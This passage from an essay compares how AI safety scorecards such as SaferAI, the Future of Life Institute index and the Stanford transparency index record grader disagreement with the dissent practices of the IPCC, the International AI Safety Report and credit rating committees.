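The critics quote two replies from the team. The team pointed out that releasing model weights earns points on six indicators, and the critics answered that GPT-4 had earned five of those six without releasing its weights. The team also said it would award points to a developer that disclosed that it did not store or sell user data. The critics thought it unreasonable to penalise researchers for failing to disclaim something they obviously didn't do.

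They had also complained that developers who rent computing power may not know how much energy they used. Since 2025, such a developer can earn the point by saying so and naming the company that has the figure. The team attributes this change partly to its conversations with companies.

The critics also wanted the results to reflect the scorers' disagreements, through error bars or lower scores on disputed indicators. Wan and colleagues still report a single agreement rate for all 1,300 scores. The 2023 scores allow a rough error bar, since the scorers disagreed on about 15 indicators per company. If they had settled each disagreement by tossing a coin, a pessimistic assumption, the standard deviation of a company's total would be √(15 × 0.25), or about 1.9 points, and that of the gap between two companies would be about 2.7. OpenAI's one-point lead over Stability AI is well within that margin,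 while Meta's 42-point lead over Amazon is far outside it. The real margin from this source should be smaller, because discussion is more likely than a coin toss to produce the right score when one scorer has missed a document.

### One grader or many

AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard, has no internal disagreement to report because one person decides the scores. That lack of disagreement doesn't make the scores more certain, and a second opinion has to come from readers or other scorecards.

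*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposes seven criteria, each graded from A to F, but doesn't grade any companies. It suggests applying the rubric through surveys, audits or Delphi studies. In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. A survey would produce a spread of grades for each criterion. A Delphi study would produce a spread for each round, so readers could also see how much disagreement remained after the experts had seen the summary.

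### Was Meta ahead of Google DeepMind?

On the same day in July 2025, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute published ratings that put Meta and Google DeepMind in opposite orders. TIME reported SaferAI's percentages, and the Future of Life Institute published its own scores:

| | SaferAI | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | C+ (2.64) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C (2.10) |
| Meta | 22% | D (1.06) |
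| Google DeepMind | 20% | C- (1.76) |
| xAI | 18% | D (1.23) |

The two scorecards put eight of the ten possible pairs of these five companies in the same order. In the other two pairs, SaferAI placed Meta above Google DeepMind and xAI, while the Institute placed it below them. SaferAI's later paper scores Meta at 21% and DeepMind still at 20%. It also cites AI Lab Watch's scores of 20% for DeepMind and 5% for Meta.

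Differences in scope can explain most of the conflict over Meta and DeepMind. SaferAI scores only the commitments in companies' frameworks, which make up one of the six equally weighted domains in the Institute's index. DeepMind leads Meta by 0.70 overall in that index, or 4.2 grade points added across the six domains. To close that gap through its framework alone, Meta would have needed a framework grade 4.2 points higher, almost the whole distance from an F to an A+. The Institute's reviewers could therefore have preferred Meta's framework, as SaferAI did, and still have placed DeepMind well ahead overall.

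DeepMind did better than Meta on matters that SaferAI leaves out. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) lists DeepMind, but not Meta, among the three companies that reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. DeepMind received a C- for risk assessment and a C+ for current harms, while Meta received a D and a D+.

SaferAI's first assessment, in October 2024, covered all of a company's public documents, including research papers. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that DeepMind had twice Meta's score in that round. Meta overtook DeepMind once SaferAI assessed only frameworks. The narrower scope may not fully explain the reversal, because SaferAI had also made its criteria more detailed and the companies had changed their policies in the meantime.

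SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, told TIME that Google scored comparatively low despite doing some good safety research, because its policies contained few solid commitments. The two organisations may therefore agree about DeepMind's research. A DeepMind spokesperson said that the reports did not cover all of the company's safety efforts.

Some real disagreement remains, because choosing a scope involves a judgment about what matters. SaferAI chose frameworks partly because they are formal, lasting commitments, while a research paper may describe something a company did only once. Someone who trusts a company's record more than its promises would choose differently. SaferAI's weights involve the same kind of judgment, as the scores in its later paper show:

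| | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 23% | 22% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 27% | 21% |
| Risk treatment | 20% | 27% |
| Risk governance | 15% | 11% |
| Overall | 21% | 20% |

Each of the four areas counts for a quarter of the total. If risk treatment counted for more than about a third, and the other three split the rest equally, DeepMind would come out ahead. Changing a few borderline scores could also reverse the one-point gap.

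Scorecards' results can differ even more when they measure different things. OpenAI came second in both of the July 2025 ratings, but in that year's transparency index it came fifth of the six companies that the Stanford-led team has scored in every edition. That index gives points for disclosing information, whatever the information reveals. In *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2025) explain that a developer that disclosed paying its data workers one cent an hour would earn the point for wages, while one that paid $20 an hour without disclosing it would not.

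### What reasons add to a number

For each of its 780 scores, SaferAI publishes its reasoning, passages from the company's framework and suggestions for improvement. This material totals more than 100,000 words, or about 130 per score. Readers can see, for example, that DeepMind scored below Meta because SaferAI marked it down for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", while Meta made firmer commitments to model risks and to monitor its systems after release. They can decide for themselves how much the wording matters.

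Published reasons are particularly useful when readers have cause to suspect favouritism. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that then came third with 24%. SaferAI discloses this, and readers can compare the passages it quotes from G42 with those it quotes from lower-scoring companies.

Giving reasons for scores also lets outsiders disagree in detail. Critics of the transparency index could go through BLOOMZ's scores one by one because the team had published a justification for each.

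Readers can see from a spread of scores whether another competent scorer would probably have given the same score, which they can't learn from a written reason. If one SaferAI researcher thought a commitment deserved 25%, a colleague thought 50%, and they settled on 50%, the published rationale would explain the 50% and omit the case for 25%. It could read exactly the same if everyone had agreed. With a published range of 25% to 50%, readers would know that the score was contested without opening the 100,000 words of explanation, but they would need both researchers' reasons to decide which of them was right.

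## Climate assessments and the International AI Safety Report

Like a scorecard publisher, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has to turn the judgments of many experts into one published statement, though it doesn't grade anyone. Two United Nations bodies founded it in 1988 to assess what scientists know about climate change. It has 195 member countries, and hundreds of scientists volunteer to write its reports. It finished its sixth and latest assessment in 2023. In December 2026 the member countries again put off talks on when to publish the seventh, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

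IPCC authors attach standard phrases such as "medium confidence" and "very likely" to their main findings, and the panel has written rules for recording disagreements that remain after discussion. The International AI Safety Report is the closest AI equivalent to an IPCC assessment, but its writers have more freedom in how they express confidence and disagreement.

### Evidence, agreement and confidence

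*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) set out the system of phrases, which authors kept for the sixth assessment. For each key finding, authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate agreement as low, medium or high. If the evidence is robust and agreement is high, they then state a level of confidence or a probability. If only one of the two has the top rating, they do so where they can, and otherwise give the two ratings, for example "robust evidence, medium agreement". If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they give only the two ratings.

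Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high. It rises with both evidence and agreement, but Mastrandrea and colleagues give no formula for combining them and allow different confidence levels for the same pair of evidence and agreement ratings. Reducing nine possible pairs to five levels loses information, much as averaging does. "Medium confidence" might describe a heavily studied question on which the studies conflict, or a neglected one on which the few existing studies agree. To find out which, a reader has to check the chapter, which is supposed to give a "traceable account" of how its authors judged the evidence and the agreement.

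In its procedures for preparing reports, the IPCC (2013) uses "agreement" to mean agreement in the scientific, technical and socio-economic literature. The author team judges how far the published studies agree rather than counting its members' votes. A team could be unanimous that agreement is low. If it split over how to read the studies and settled on "medium", readers would see only the "medium". The rating therefore doesn't show disagreement among the people who assessed the studies, which the Future of Life Institute's averages also leave out.

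Mastrandrea and colleagues do address disagreement inside the team. They warn that a group tends to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and they suggest that each author write down an individual assessment before any discussion. They also want teams to notice when people change their minds because of the group, and to allow time to review those changes. The individual assessments would be the IPCC's closest equivalent to reviewer grades, but Mastrandrea and colleagues don't ask teams to publish them.

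### The likelihood scale

Authors use a separate scale for findings to which they can give a probability.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The probability can come from observations, model runs or a formal survey of experts. Authors rate confidence separately, so they can call an outcome likely and still have only medium confidence in the research behind the estimate. If they give a likelihood with no level of confidence, readers can assume that confidence is high or very high. Where the evidence is overwhelming, authors may drop the qualifiers, as they did in 2021 when they called it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land.

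Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know. Scorecards have no such safeguard. A C for risk assessment can mean that a company's practices are mediocre, or that the reviewers had too little information to justify a higher or lower grade.

### One finding, step by step

The IPCC's 2021 summary of the physical science, part of the sixth assessment, includes projections of how far the average sea level will rise by 2100. The projection for very high emissions adds together the rise caused by seawater expanding as it warms, glaciers melting, and the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica losing ice.

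Scientists understand some of these causes fairly well, including the expansion of seawater and the melting of glaciers, but they know far less about whether parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could collapse quickly, for instance through the failure of tall ice cliffs at its edge. Few studies have tried to estimate this, and their results differ widely. The authors therefore had at least medium confidence in projections of the better-understood processes and low confidence in projections of rapid collapse.

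The assessment gave a likely range of 0.63 to 1.01 metres above the average level of 1995–2014, using only the better-understood processes. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, so the chance of a result outside the range is up to about one in three. If that chance is split evenly between the two sides, there is up to a one-in-six chance of more than 1.01 metres, before counting any rapid collapse. The assessment labelled the projections "medium confidence" because readers would otherwise have assumed high confidence.

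The same summary also covers extreme outcomes, which may be improbable but would do the most damage. It says a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 can't be ruled out under very high emissions, and labels this "low confidence". The accompanying graph shows this as a dashed line outside the shaded likely range.

The authors printed the 2-metre figure separately from the likely range. Stretching the range to cover it would have hidden how weak the evidence for it was, and if they had left it out, readers would have taken 1.01 metres as roughly the worst case. Printing it separately is like giving a grade of C with a note that one line of evidence, much weaker than the rest, points to an F. Readers still can't tell whether all the authors were happy with this treatment.

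### The rules on differing views

Under the IPCC's rules, different kinds of disagreement are recorded in different places. The governing principles (IPCC, 2013) cover disagreement among governments, while more detailed procedures cover disagreement involving authors and reviewers.

| Disagreement | What the rules require | Where readers can look |
|---|---|---|
| Published research supports conflicting views | Authors identify the well-supported views and give the arguments for each | The chapter |
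| A scientifically valid view doesn't fit the consensus | Lead authors record it | The chapter |
| Significant scientific differences remain after review | Review editors make sure that an annex describes them | An annex |
| Governments can't agree on a scientific point | The panel explains the differing views and, on request, records them | The document concerned |
| Governments can't agree on policy or procedure | The panel records the differing views, as appropriate | The report of the session |
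| Authors and IPCC officials can't agree on how to correct an error | The IPCC posts a "Contested Erratum" statement | The IPCC website |

Each chapter of an IPCC report has two to four review editors, who can't be authors or reviewers of that chapter. They check that the authors have properly considered every substantive comment, advise on contentious issues, make sure the text reflects genuine controversies, and then report in writing. The AI scorecards have no equivalent role. After finalizing a report, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' responses. By contrast, the Stanford-led team promised companies in 2023 that it would keep their correspondence about scores private.

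This is formally close to a right to publish a minority statement, but in practice it depends on the lead authors, who remain responsible for the text. They decide which views have "significant scientific or technical support", and an author can't insist on including a view that colleagues consider invalid. A chapter without a dissenting view may therefore mean that nobody disagreed, or that nobody's disagreement met the standard.

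Governments have more power over the Summary for Policymakers, the short document at the front of each volume, than over the chapters. The summary is the part most people read. Governments approve it line by line, in a session where the authors check that it stays consistent with the chapters. Governments only "accept" the chapters, which means they consider them balanced but haven't agreed on the wording. Because the panel tries to decide everything by consensus, one determined government can hold up a sentence that all the others support.

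The principles allow a government to have its objection recorded while letting the sentence stand. Austria did this in 2007. A footnote in that year's mitigation summary records that Austria could not agree with a sentence about nuclear power's future share of electricity supply. The footnote doesn't explain why, but it is still more specific than anything the Future of Life Institute publishes about an individual reviewer's disagreement with a grade.

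### Ice sheets and the 2007 summary

The IPCC's 2007 summary of the physical science projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The underlying models covered expanding seawater, melting glaciers and the slow response of the ice sheets. They didn't include rapid ice loss from Greenland and West Antarctica, although that loss had already significantly affected sea level over the previous 15 years.

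Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, argued that this range gave policymakers a false picture. They pointed out that West Antarctica alone holds enough ice to raise sea level by about 5 metres, and that models without rapid ice loss couldn't fully explain the rise already observed. Although scientists had become less sure about the ice sheets since the 2001 assessment, the new range was narrower, and its top was below the earlier maximum of 88 centimetres. The two ranges were not calculated in quite the same way.

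The summary disclosed the omission, stating that larger values could not be excluded and that understanding was too limited to give an upper bound. *A closer look at the IPCC report*, a letter published in January 2008, accused Oppenheimer and colleagues of making misleading statements, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the summary's authors to understate the risk.

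Both sides have a point. The summary's wording was accurate, and an invented upper bound would have been worse than none. But Oppenheimer and colleagues were mainly concerned with what readers remember. They expected policymakers to anchor on the printed numbers, and complained that caveats from the chapters were cryptic in the summaries or left out. A planner who remembered only one number from the 2007 summary would probably have remembered 59 centimetres.

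The longer-term outlook disappeared more completely. The 2001 summary had estimated numerically how much West Antarctica might add to sea level after 2100, but the 2007 summary of the physical science didn't mention the West Antarctic ice sheet at all. Oppenheimer and colleagues presumed that the authors could no longer agree on it, because recent observations had exposed the weakness of the models. Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Michael Oppenheimer later used interviews to study how the earlier consensus had broken down. Curry (2012), *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, reproduces the abstract of their paper.

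The rules on differing views gave only partial protection here. The chapters described the models' limitations, as the rules require, so a specialist could find the problem. But the summary gave a qualified range for one question and omitted another. Scorecard panels can't leave out a result in this way, because grades can be averaged however far apart they are.

### Does consensus hide the extremes?

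Oppenheimer and colleagues saw the sea-level range as one case of a general problem. If several models share an omission, their results can agree closely and all be wrong in the same direction. The 2007 projections of warming included feedback from the carbon cycle (the exchange of carbon between air, land and sea), but the estimated uncertainty came largely from models that left out poorly understood processes such as the release of carbon from thawing permafrost. Models of the cost of cutting emissions mostly left out how climate policy can speed up innovation.

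Their best historical example is the ozone layer. From 1974, scientists projected its depletion with models of reactions between gases. Nearly all the models left out another class of reactions that most researchers had dismissed years earlier. Some scientists worried about these reactions, but assessments generally played down the uncertainty until 1985, when researchers reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. The dismissed reactions turned out to explain the hole.

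Hansen (2007) described a similar caution among climate scientists, which he called "scientific reticence", and warned that it could help lock in future disasters. He drew on personal experience, including of how the IPCC built consensus on sea level.

These examples show that an assessment can leave out an extreme possibility that later proves important, but not how often this happens. Critics naturally choose cases in which the worried minority was right, and nobody in this exchange counted the alarming ideas that assessments were right to leave out. The case for reporting extreme possibilities doesn't depend on that count, however, because a government may want to prepare for a catastrophic outcome even if most experts think it improbable, and it can't do so if the assessment doesn't mention it.

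Some of the IPCC's later practice addresses the criticism. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the panel's procedures, and Mastrandrea and colleagues adopted key parts of its recommendations. They encouraged authors to report the tails, with numbers where possible, and to explain the factors that set the outer limits of a range. They also advised authors to write down their individual views before discussion, because estimates formed in a group may be too narrow.

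Oppenheimer and colleagues had also suggested surveying experts where the models were inadequate. The low-confidence sea-level projections of 2021 used such a survey, along with a model of collapsing ice cliffs. The published figure of nearly 2 metres therefore partly reflects expert judgment that the 2007 method had no way to include.

One of the 2007 proposals, from Oppenheimer and colleagues, went further and called for more short reports on particular risks, "perhaps even by competing teams of experts". The IPCC published a special report on the ocean and ice in 2019, but a single team wrote it. Competing teams would make disagreement visible, as SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute did unintentionally when they ranked Meta and Google DeepMind in opposite orders.

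### The figures that governments removed in 2014

Governments met in Berlin in April 2014 to approve the summary of the fifth assessment's volume on mitigation, or limiting climate change. The draft included figures that grouped countries by income and showed each group's emissions. Much of the recent growth in emissions had come from the upper-middle-income group, which included China. Several governments objected to the grouping, and the figures were removed from the summary.

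The dispute was more about how the chart could affect United Nations climate talks than about whether the data were correct. In those talks, countries argue over who should cut emissions and by how much, and the older division between developed and developing countries had shaped their obligations. An official chart grouping countries by income could have strengthened the case for asking more of middle-income countries.

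The report's authors disagreed about what had happened. In *Science* that July, David Victor and two colleagues criticised the removal of the material. In the same issue, Navroz Dubash and two others argued that the choice of how to group countries has political implications of its own, so in their view the draft figures were not neutral to begin with.

The figures remained in the longer technical summary and in the chapters, which governments don't edit line by line. Readers could find them there and compare the approved text with the drafts that the IPCC publishes, but someone who read only the Summary for Policymakers would have no reason to look. If the governments had kept the figures and recorded the objections, as they did with Austria's in 2007, that reader would have seen both the data and the dispute. But recording an objection requires the objecting government's consent, and a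 government has little reason to accept a footnote if it can get the figure removed.

The countries shown in the 2014 figures had a say in whether the summary would include those figures. The AI scorecards covered so far don't give companies a similar say over the final text. The Stanford-led team lets companies contest their scores, but its own researchers make the final decision.

### A quarrel over the minutes

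IPCC members are still arguing about how much of their disagreement to put on record. At their March 2026 meeting in Bangkok, they had to approve the draft reports of three earlier sessions. Under the rules, differences over policy and procedure belong in these reports. The drafts didn't name the speakers. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) covers the dispute.

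Germany and Belgium complained of a lack of transparency, and France said that without countries' positions it was difficult to understand what had happened. Panama wanted the reports to include the names of countries and the number of speakers on each side. Saudi Arabia opposed the numbers because every member's view has equal weight, and proposed labelling each speaker only as from a developed or a developing country. India argued that the number of countries speaking for or against a position doesn't matter because the IPCC works by consensus. Belgium replied that nobody wanted to abandon consensus and that the aim was only more transparency. The members couldn't agree, and they deferred all three reports to their next session.

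India's argument has some force for a body that decides by consensus, where one objection can block a decision as effectively as forty. A count of objections would still help outsiders see whether an objector was isolated, and so whether a compromise was likely. The argument fails for a scorecard that averages grades, because every reviewer's grade changes the result.

Saudi Arabia's proposal resembles the partial anonymity a scorecard could offer by identifying a reviewer only as, say, an academic. The anonymity was limited in this case because Earth Negotiations Bulletin, an independent reporting service, had named the countries on each side.

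### Who controls the International AI Safety Report

Governments asked for the International AI Safety Report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. An interim edition came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

Governments don't have to approve the text of the International AI Safety Report, so they could not have removed a figure from it as they did in Berlin. In Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), a team of more than 30 writers had full discretion over the content, and Bengio had ultimate responsibility for it. An Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations gave only technical feedback. Senior advisers, civil society groups and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI,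 also commented on drafts. The writers used this feedback "where appropriate".

Several people who assess companies for the scorecards also worked on the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Stuart Russell, one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, was a senior adviser. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI led a chapter, and Rishi Bommasani of the Stanford-led transparency index was in the writing group.

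The drawback of the writers' independence is that nobody else has to endorse the report. According to its disclaimer, the 2026 edition doesn't necessarily represent the views of the Chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments that supported it. When governments approve an IPCC summary, each has accepted its wording or had the chance to record an objection. A nominee on the AI panel could object to a whole chapter and still be listed as a contributor.

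### How it marks disputed questions

The interim *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) states that its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". It reports that some experts thought a slowdown in progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely.

They also explained why they disagreed. Some expected that developers could make rapid progress, and fix problems such as unreliability, by using more computing power and data and refining existing techniques, while others expected this to take new research breakthroughs. The contributors traced many of their differences about the risks to different expectations of how society would respond, how well the response would work, and how fast AI would advance. This is more useful than an unexplained spread of grades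 because readers can see what evidence might change an expert's mind, and two years of further progress have since provided some of that evidence.

The first full edition, in January 2025, grouped expert opinion on loss of control in much the same way. Some experts considered it implausible that AI systems would escape human control within the next several years, some considered it likely, and some saw it as a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm could be severe. Readers can't tell how many experts held each view, or whether they were the report's own contributors or others in the field. On the ladder of disclosure for scorecards, this is close to unattributed comments, though the report gives better reasons for the views.

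The executive summary of the 2026 edition no longer contrasts the views of different groups of experts when it forecasts the pace of progress. Bengio and colleagues write that between then and 2030 progress could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. Readers could conclude that every expert is equally unsure, when some may be confident of a slowdown and others of an acceleration. For more specific scenarios and forecasts, the 2026 edition draws on research by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Forecasting Research Institute. Such forecasts can show how far apart the experts are if the publisher includes the individual answers or their spread as well as the median.

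The interim edition also has a short note of differing views, in which a member of the Expert Advisory Panel objected to the report's tone, fearing that readers would think the outlook for humanity was bleak whatever anyone did. The note counts as a full minority statement because it gives a reason, but it concerns the report's presentation rather than any particular finding.

A government that dislikes the text can't change it, so its strongest protest is to withhold its support. The interim panel had nominees from 30 countries, including an official from the US Department of Commerce. The 2026 edition lists all of those countries except the United States, which TIME reported had declined to back the report. The list comes with no explanation, so a reader would have to compare it with the 2024 one to notice that a country had left.

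## Credit rating committees

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. A small committee judges a company, a government or a financial product, and the agency publishes the result as a letter code. Credit ratings therefore resemble AI scorecards more closely than climate assessments do. S&P and Fitch start at AAA and go down through AA+, AA and AA-. Moody's writes the same grades as Aaa, Aa1, Aa2 and Aa3. Analysts call each step a notch.

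Three agencies dominate the credit rating market, and regulators in the United States and Europe oversee them. Written rules set out who may vote on their committees and what happens when members disagree, but the agencies publish almost nothing about the disagreements themselves. Investors mostly see disagreement when two agencies rate the same borrower differently.

### From proposal to published rating

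Most ratings begin when a borrower (the issuer) asks for one and agrees to pay. A lead analyst collects evidence, often in meetings with the issuer's managers, applies the agency's published methodology and recommends a rating to a committee. S&P Global Ratings' *CLO Spotlight* (2022) describes the same process for one kind of loan-backed security.

Moody's *Procedures and Methodologies Used to Determine Credit Ratings*, a 2019 filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes how a rating committee decides. The chair encourages members to voice dissenting views, whatever their seniority. After the discussion, the lead analyst makes a recommendation and votes first. All votes count equally, and the majority wins.

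Later voters therefore know what the person who has studied the issuer most closely thinks. In its *Credit Rating Agencies multi-firm review* (2025), the UK's Financial Conduct Authority praised a different order, in which the most senior people at one or more agencies voted last so that juniors couldn't simply follow them.

IEEFA's *Going beyond methodology*, an outside overview of the industry, describes rating committees as deciding by simple majority. Fitch's committees instead decide by consensus, according to Fitch Ratings' *The Rating Process* (2023). They normally have five to nine voting members, including at least one from outside the immediate sector or region. A member who can't accept the consensus must start an internal appeal, and the chair must start one if no consensus emerges.

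A new committee then meets, typically within two business days, with at least two new members. It considers the original evidence, the first committee's recommendation and a summary of the appeal. If one of the new members appeals again, a further committee can decide by majority. A Fitch analyst who mildly disagrees must therefore either go along with colleagues or force another meeting. Many presumably go along, so a Fitch consensus can include people who would have picked a different rating if asked separately.

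Once the committee has decided, the analyst tells the issuer the rating and the main reasons for it. Fitch usually sends a draft of its announcement and gives the issuer at least 24 hours to point out factual errors or confidential information. The issuer can also ask for an appeal, but Fitch and Moody's require relevant new information.

If an appeal changes a rating, Fitch discloses that fact but not the original rating, which a committee decided a few days earlier. Investors therefore cannot tell how many notches the rating moved.

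### Votes and dissent stay inside

In its *Core Principles for the Conduct of Rating Committees* (2011), Moody's forbids analysts to reveal "the vote breakdown or the fact that an Analyst might have disagreed". They should not name the committee's members either. The same policy calls for "full consideration of dissenting or controversial views" inside the committee. The 2019 filing still restricts voting results to Moody's employees.

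Fitch usually has no votes to disclose. It doesn't record individual votes or opinions unless a member appeals.

Two smaller agencies are somewhat more open. The Indian agency Acuité has its committees record any member's note of dissent in the minutes, but tells members not to quote individual decisions to outsiders (*Functioning of Rating Committee Composition, Process, Responsibilities & Evaluation*, 2025). HR Ratings, a Mexican agency that advertises "total transparency", promises to list its committee members in the order they vote, but doesn't give vote counts there.

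| | Decision rule | Individual votes | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | Majority | Confidential to staff | Encouraged in committee, not disclosed outside |
| Fitch Ratings | Consensus | Not recorded unless a member appeals | Member must appeal |
| Acuité | Majority, with a casting vote for the chair | Not to be quoted outside | Note in the minutes |
| HR Ratings | More than half of members present | No counts given with the voting rules | No provision given with the voting rules |

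None of these four agencies' policies provides for publishing vote counts. The agencies disclose less about disagreement than the Future of Life Institute, which names its reviewers and quotes some of their disagreements.

The agencies explain their ratings. Fitch's announcements give the main factors behind a rating and what could change it. They also disclose every "criteria variation", a case in which the committee adjusted the published method, and any effect this had on the rating. Investors can therefore see that a committee departed from its usual method, but not whether any members objected.

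Moody's doesn't explain in its policy why it keeps votes secret. One plausible reason is that a published 4–3 vote would suggest to investors that a downgrade was close, and they might sell before the agency had decided on one. Issuers, who pay most of the fees, could also put pressure on analysts they knew had voted against them.

### What the SEC requires

Two SEC rules cover most of this for agencies registered in the United States. One of them, Rule 17g-2, deals with records. The version in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2016) requires an agency to record which analysts helped determine each current rating and who approved it. The agency must also keep the rating's work papers and any emails or other communications about it for three years, and give them to the SEC promptly on request.

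The rule doesn't list votes or dissent among the records an agency must make. The agency has to keep an email in which an analyst objects, but there may be no record of an objection made aloud.

Under Rule 17g-2, if a quantitative model was a substantial part of rating an asset-backed security (one that pays investors from a pool of loans or other assets), the agency must record why the final rating differed materially from the model's result. The provision doesn't require the agency to publish that record, and it doesn't cover ordinary company or government ratings.

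Rule 17g-7 deals with disclosure. An agency must publish a standard form with each rating action, apart from some involving foreign issuers whose securities are sold only abroad. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure requirements* (2026) lists what goes in it, including:

- the rating's potential limitations, such as types of risk it excludes
- the reliability and quality of the data, and any limits on access to documents
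- factors reasonably likely to change the rating, and how large the change could be
- the expected probability of default, and the expected loss if the borrower does default
- up to five assumptions that would affect the rating most if they proved wrong, with examples of their effect
- who paid for the rating

Someone responsible for the rating must also sign a statement that it was independent and based solely on the merits of what was rated.

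No AI scorecard publishes nearly this much about the uncertainty of a grade. A scorecard that followed the rule on assumptions might disclose, for example, that a company's C+ would fall to a C- if the company broke its promise to test models before release. But the SEC uses "uncertainty" to mean uncertainty about data, and the form has no item for votes or dissent, so a committee that split 4–3 could fill it in exactly as a unanimous one would.

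Agencies must also publish their rating histories in a machine-readable file. Ratings that the issuer paid for must appear within 12 months, and other ratings within 24. Anyone can compare how different agencies rated the same borrower over time, but the file contains nothing about disagreements within each committee.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's main law on rating agencies is Regulation 1060/2009. In the consolidated text (European Union, 2024), the record-keeping duties resemble the American ones, but agencies must keep the files for at least five years and make them available on request to the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises them. Agencies must record who took part in each decision and who approved it but, as in the United States, they do not have to record individual votes.

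EU agencies have to publish somewhat more about people and methods. Each rating must include the name and job title of the lead analyst and the name and position of the person mainly responsible for approving it. If investors might otherwise overlook a significant deviation from the main methodology, the agency must explain it in the rating. The EU therefore requires agencies to disclose some deviations that the SEC's record-keeping rule only requires them to keep on file.

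Agencies must also state a rating's limitations prominently, say whether they were satisfied with the information available, and explain how far they verified what the issuer told them. They must include best-case and worst-case ratings. If the data are too poor to support a credible rating, they must not issue one, or must withdraw an existing one. AI scorecards could use a similar rule for companies where reviewers had "not much to evaluate".

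When an agency changes a sovereign rating, which is a rating of a government, its public research report must include a summary of the minutes of the committee meeting that made the decision. This is the only information from committee meetings that agencies must publish. Company ratings and unchanged sovereign ratings don't come with such a summary.

The regulation doesn't specify what the summary must contain, and agencies have tended to use standard wording. Moody's typically lists the main points raised, such as whether the government's finances have materially weakened. S&P typically states that the chair gave every voting member a chance to speak. Readers can't tell from either wording whether anyone disagreed.

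Most of the formality therefore benefits the supervisor, whose officials can ask for work papers and emails that may show disagreement among committee members. Investors get only the outcome and the reasons for it.

### What supervisors found

Supervisors with access to the files can check whether committees are as independent as their rules imply. Between February and October 2013, ESMA investigated how Fitch, Moody's and S&P rated governments. ESMA (2013) raised concerns that some of the failings and risks it found, including the type of involvement senior management had in sovereign ratings, might compromise the independence of the rating process.

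The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper, reported that in at least one case a member of an agency's board had discussed rating actions with senior analysts or voted on them. It also reported that ESMA believed senior managers had driven some decisions, with lead analysts involved late or only to a limited extent. In at least one case, managers had told lead analysts which countries to bring to the committee and what to recommend.

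Publishing the vote would not have exposed that last problem, because a 7–0 vote may reflect obedience more than agreement if a manager has already chosen the recommendation. ESMA found specific instances of such interference but didn't estimate how common it was, so its work is stronger evidence that interference happened than that it affected most sovereign ratings.

For the FCA's 2025 review, staff read the procedures of a sample of UK-registered agencies and watched both live and mock committee meetings. All the agencies the FCA met decided collectively, and no individual had a veto. But members who joined remotely generally participated less and challenged the analysis less than those in the room. Some people had sat on committees even though their agency's policies made them ineligible.

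The FCA also heard few references to how a recommendation followed from the methodology, and concluded that outcomes may vary with how a committee operates. It expects agencies to document any deviation and clearly explain the reason for it. The review doesn't name the agencies or say how often each problem occurred, and people may behave better when a regulator is watching. Still, nobody has published a comparable outside inspection of an AI scorecard panel.

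### The split over the United States

When two agencies rate the same borrower differently, investors call the result a split rating. The US government had one for nearly 14 years:

| | S&P | Fitch | Moody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 5 August 2011 | AAA | AAA | Aaa |
| From 5 August 2011 | AA+ | AAA | Aaa |
| From 1 August 2023 | AA+ | AA+ | Aaa |
| From 16 May 2025 | AA+ | AA+ | Aa1 |

S&P was the first to downgrade the United States, days after Congress narrowly avoided a default by raising the legal limit on government borrowing. It argued that political brinkmanship had made American policymaking less stable and predictable, and that the plan to cut deficits was too small. Moody's and Fitch had much the same evidence but kept the top rating. When Fitch downgraded in 2023, it cited rising debt, expected budget deterioration and repeated standoffs over the borrowing limit. When Moody's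 downgraded in 2025, it gave most weight to more than a decade of growth in debt and interest costs.

The 2011 downgrade also shows what can happen when an issuer checks a draft. The US Treasury found that S&P had overstated projected ten-year deficits by about $2 trillion. S&P corrected its figures but kept the downgrade, because it considered the near-term effect small and still had political concerns. The Treasury disputed the decision publicly, so investors could judge a disagreement that a private appeal would have hidden.

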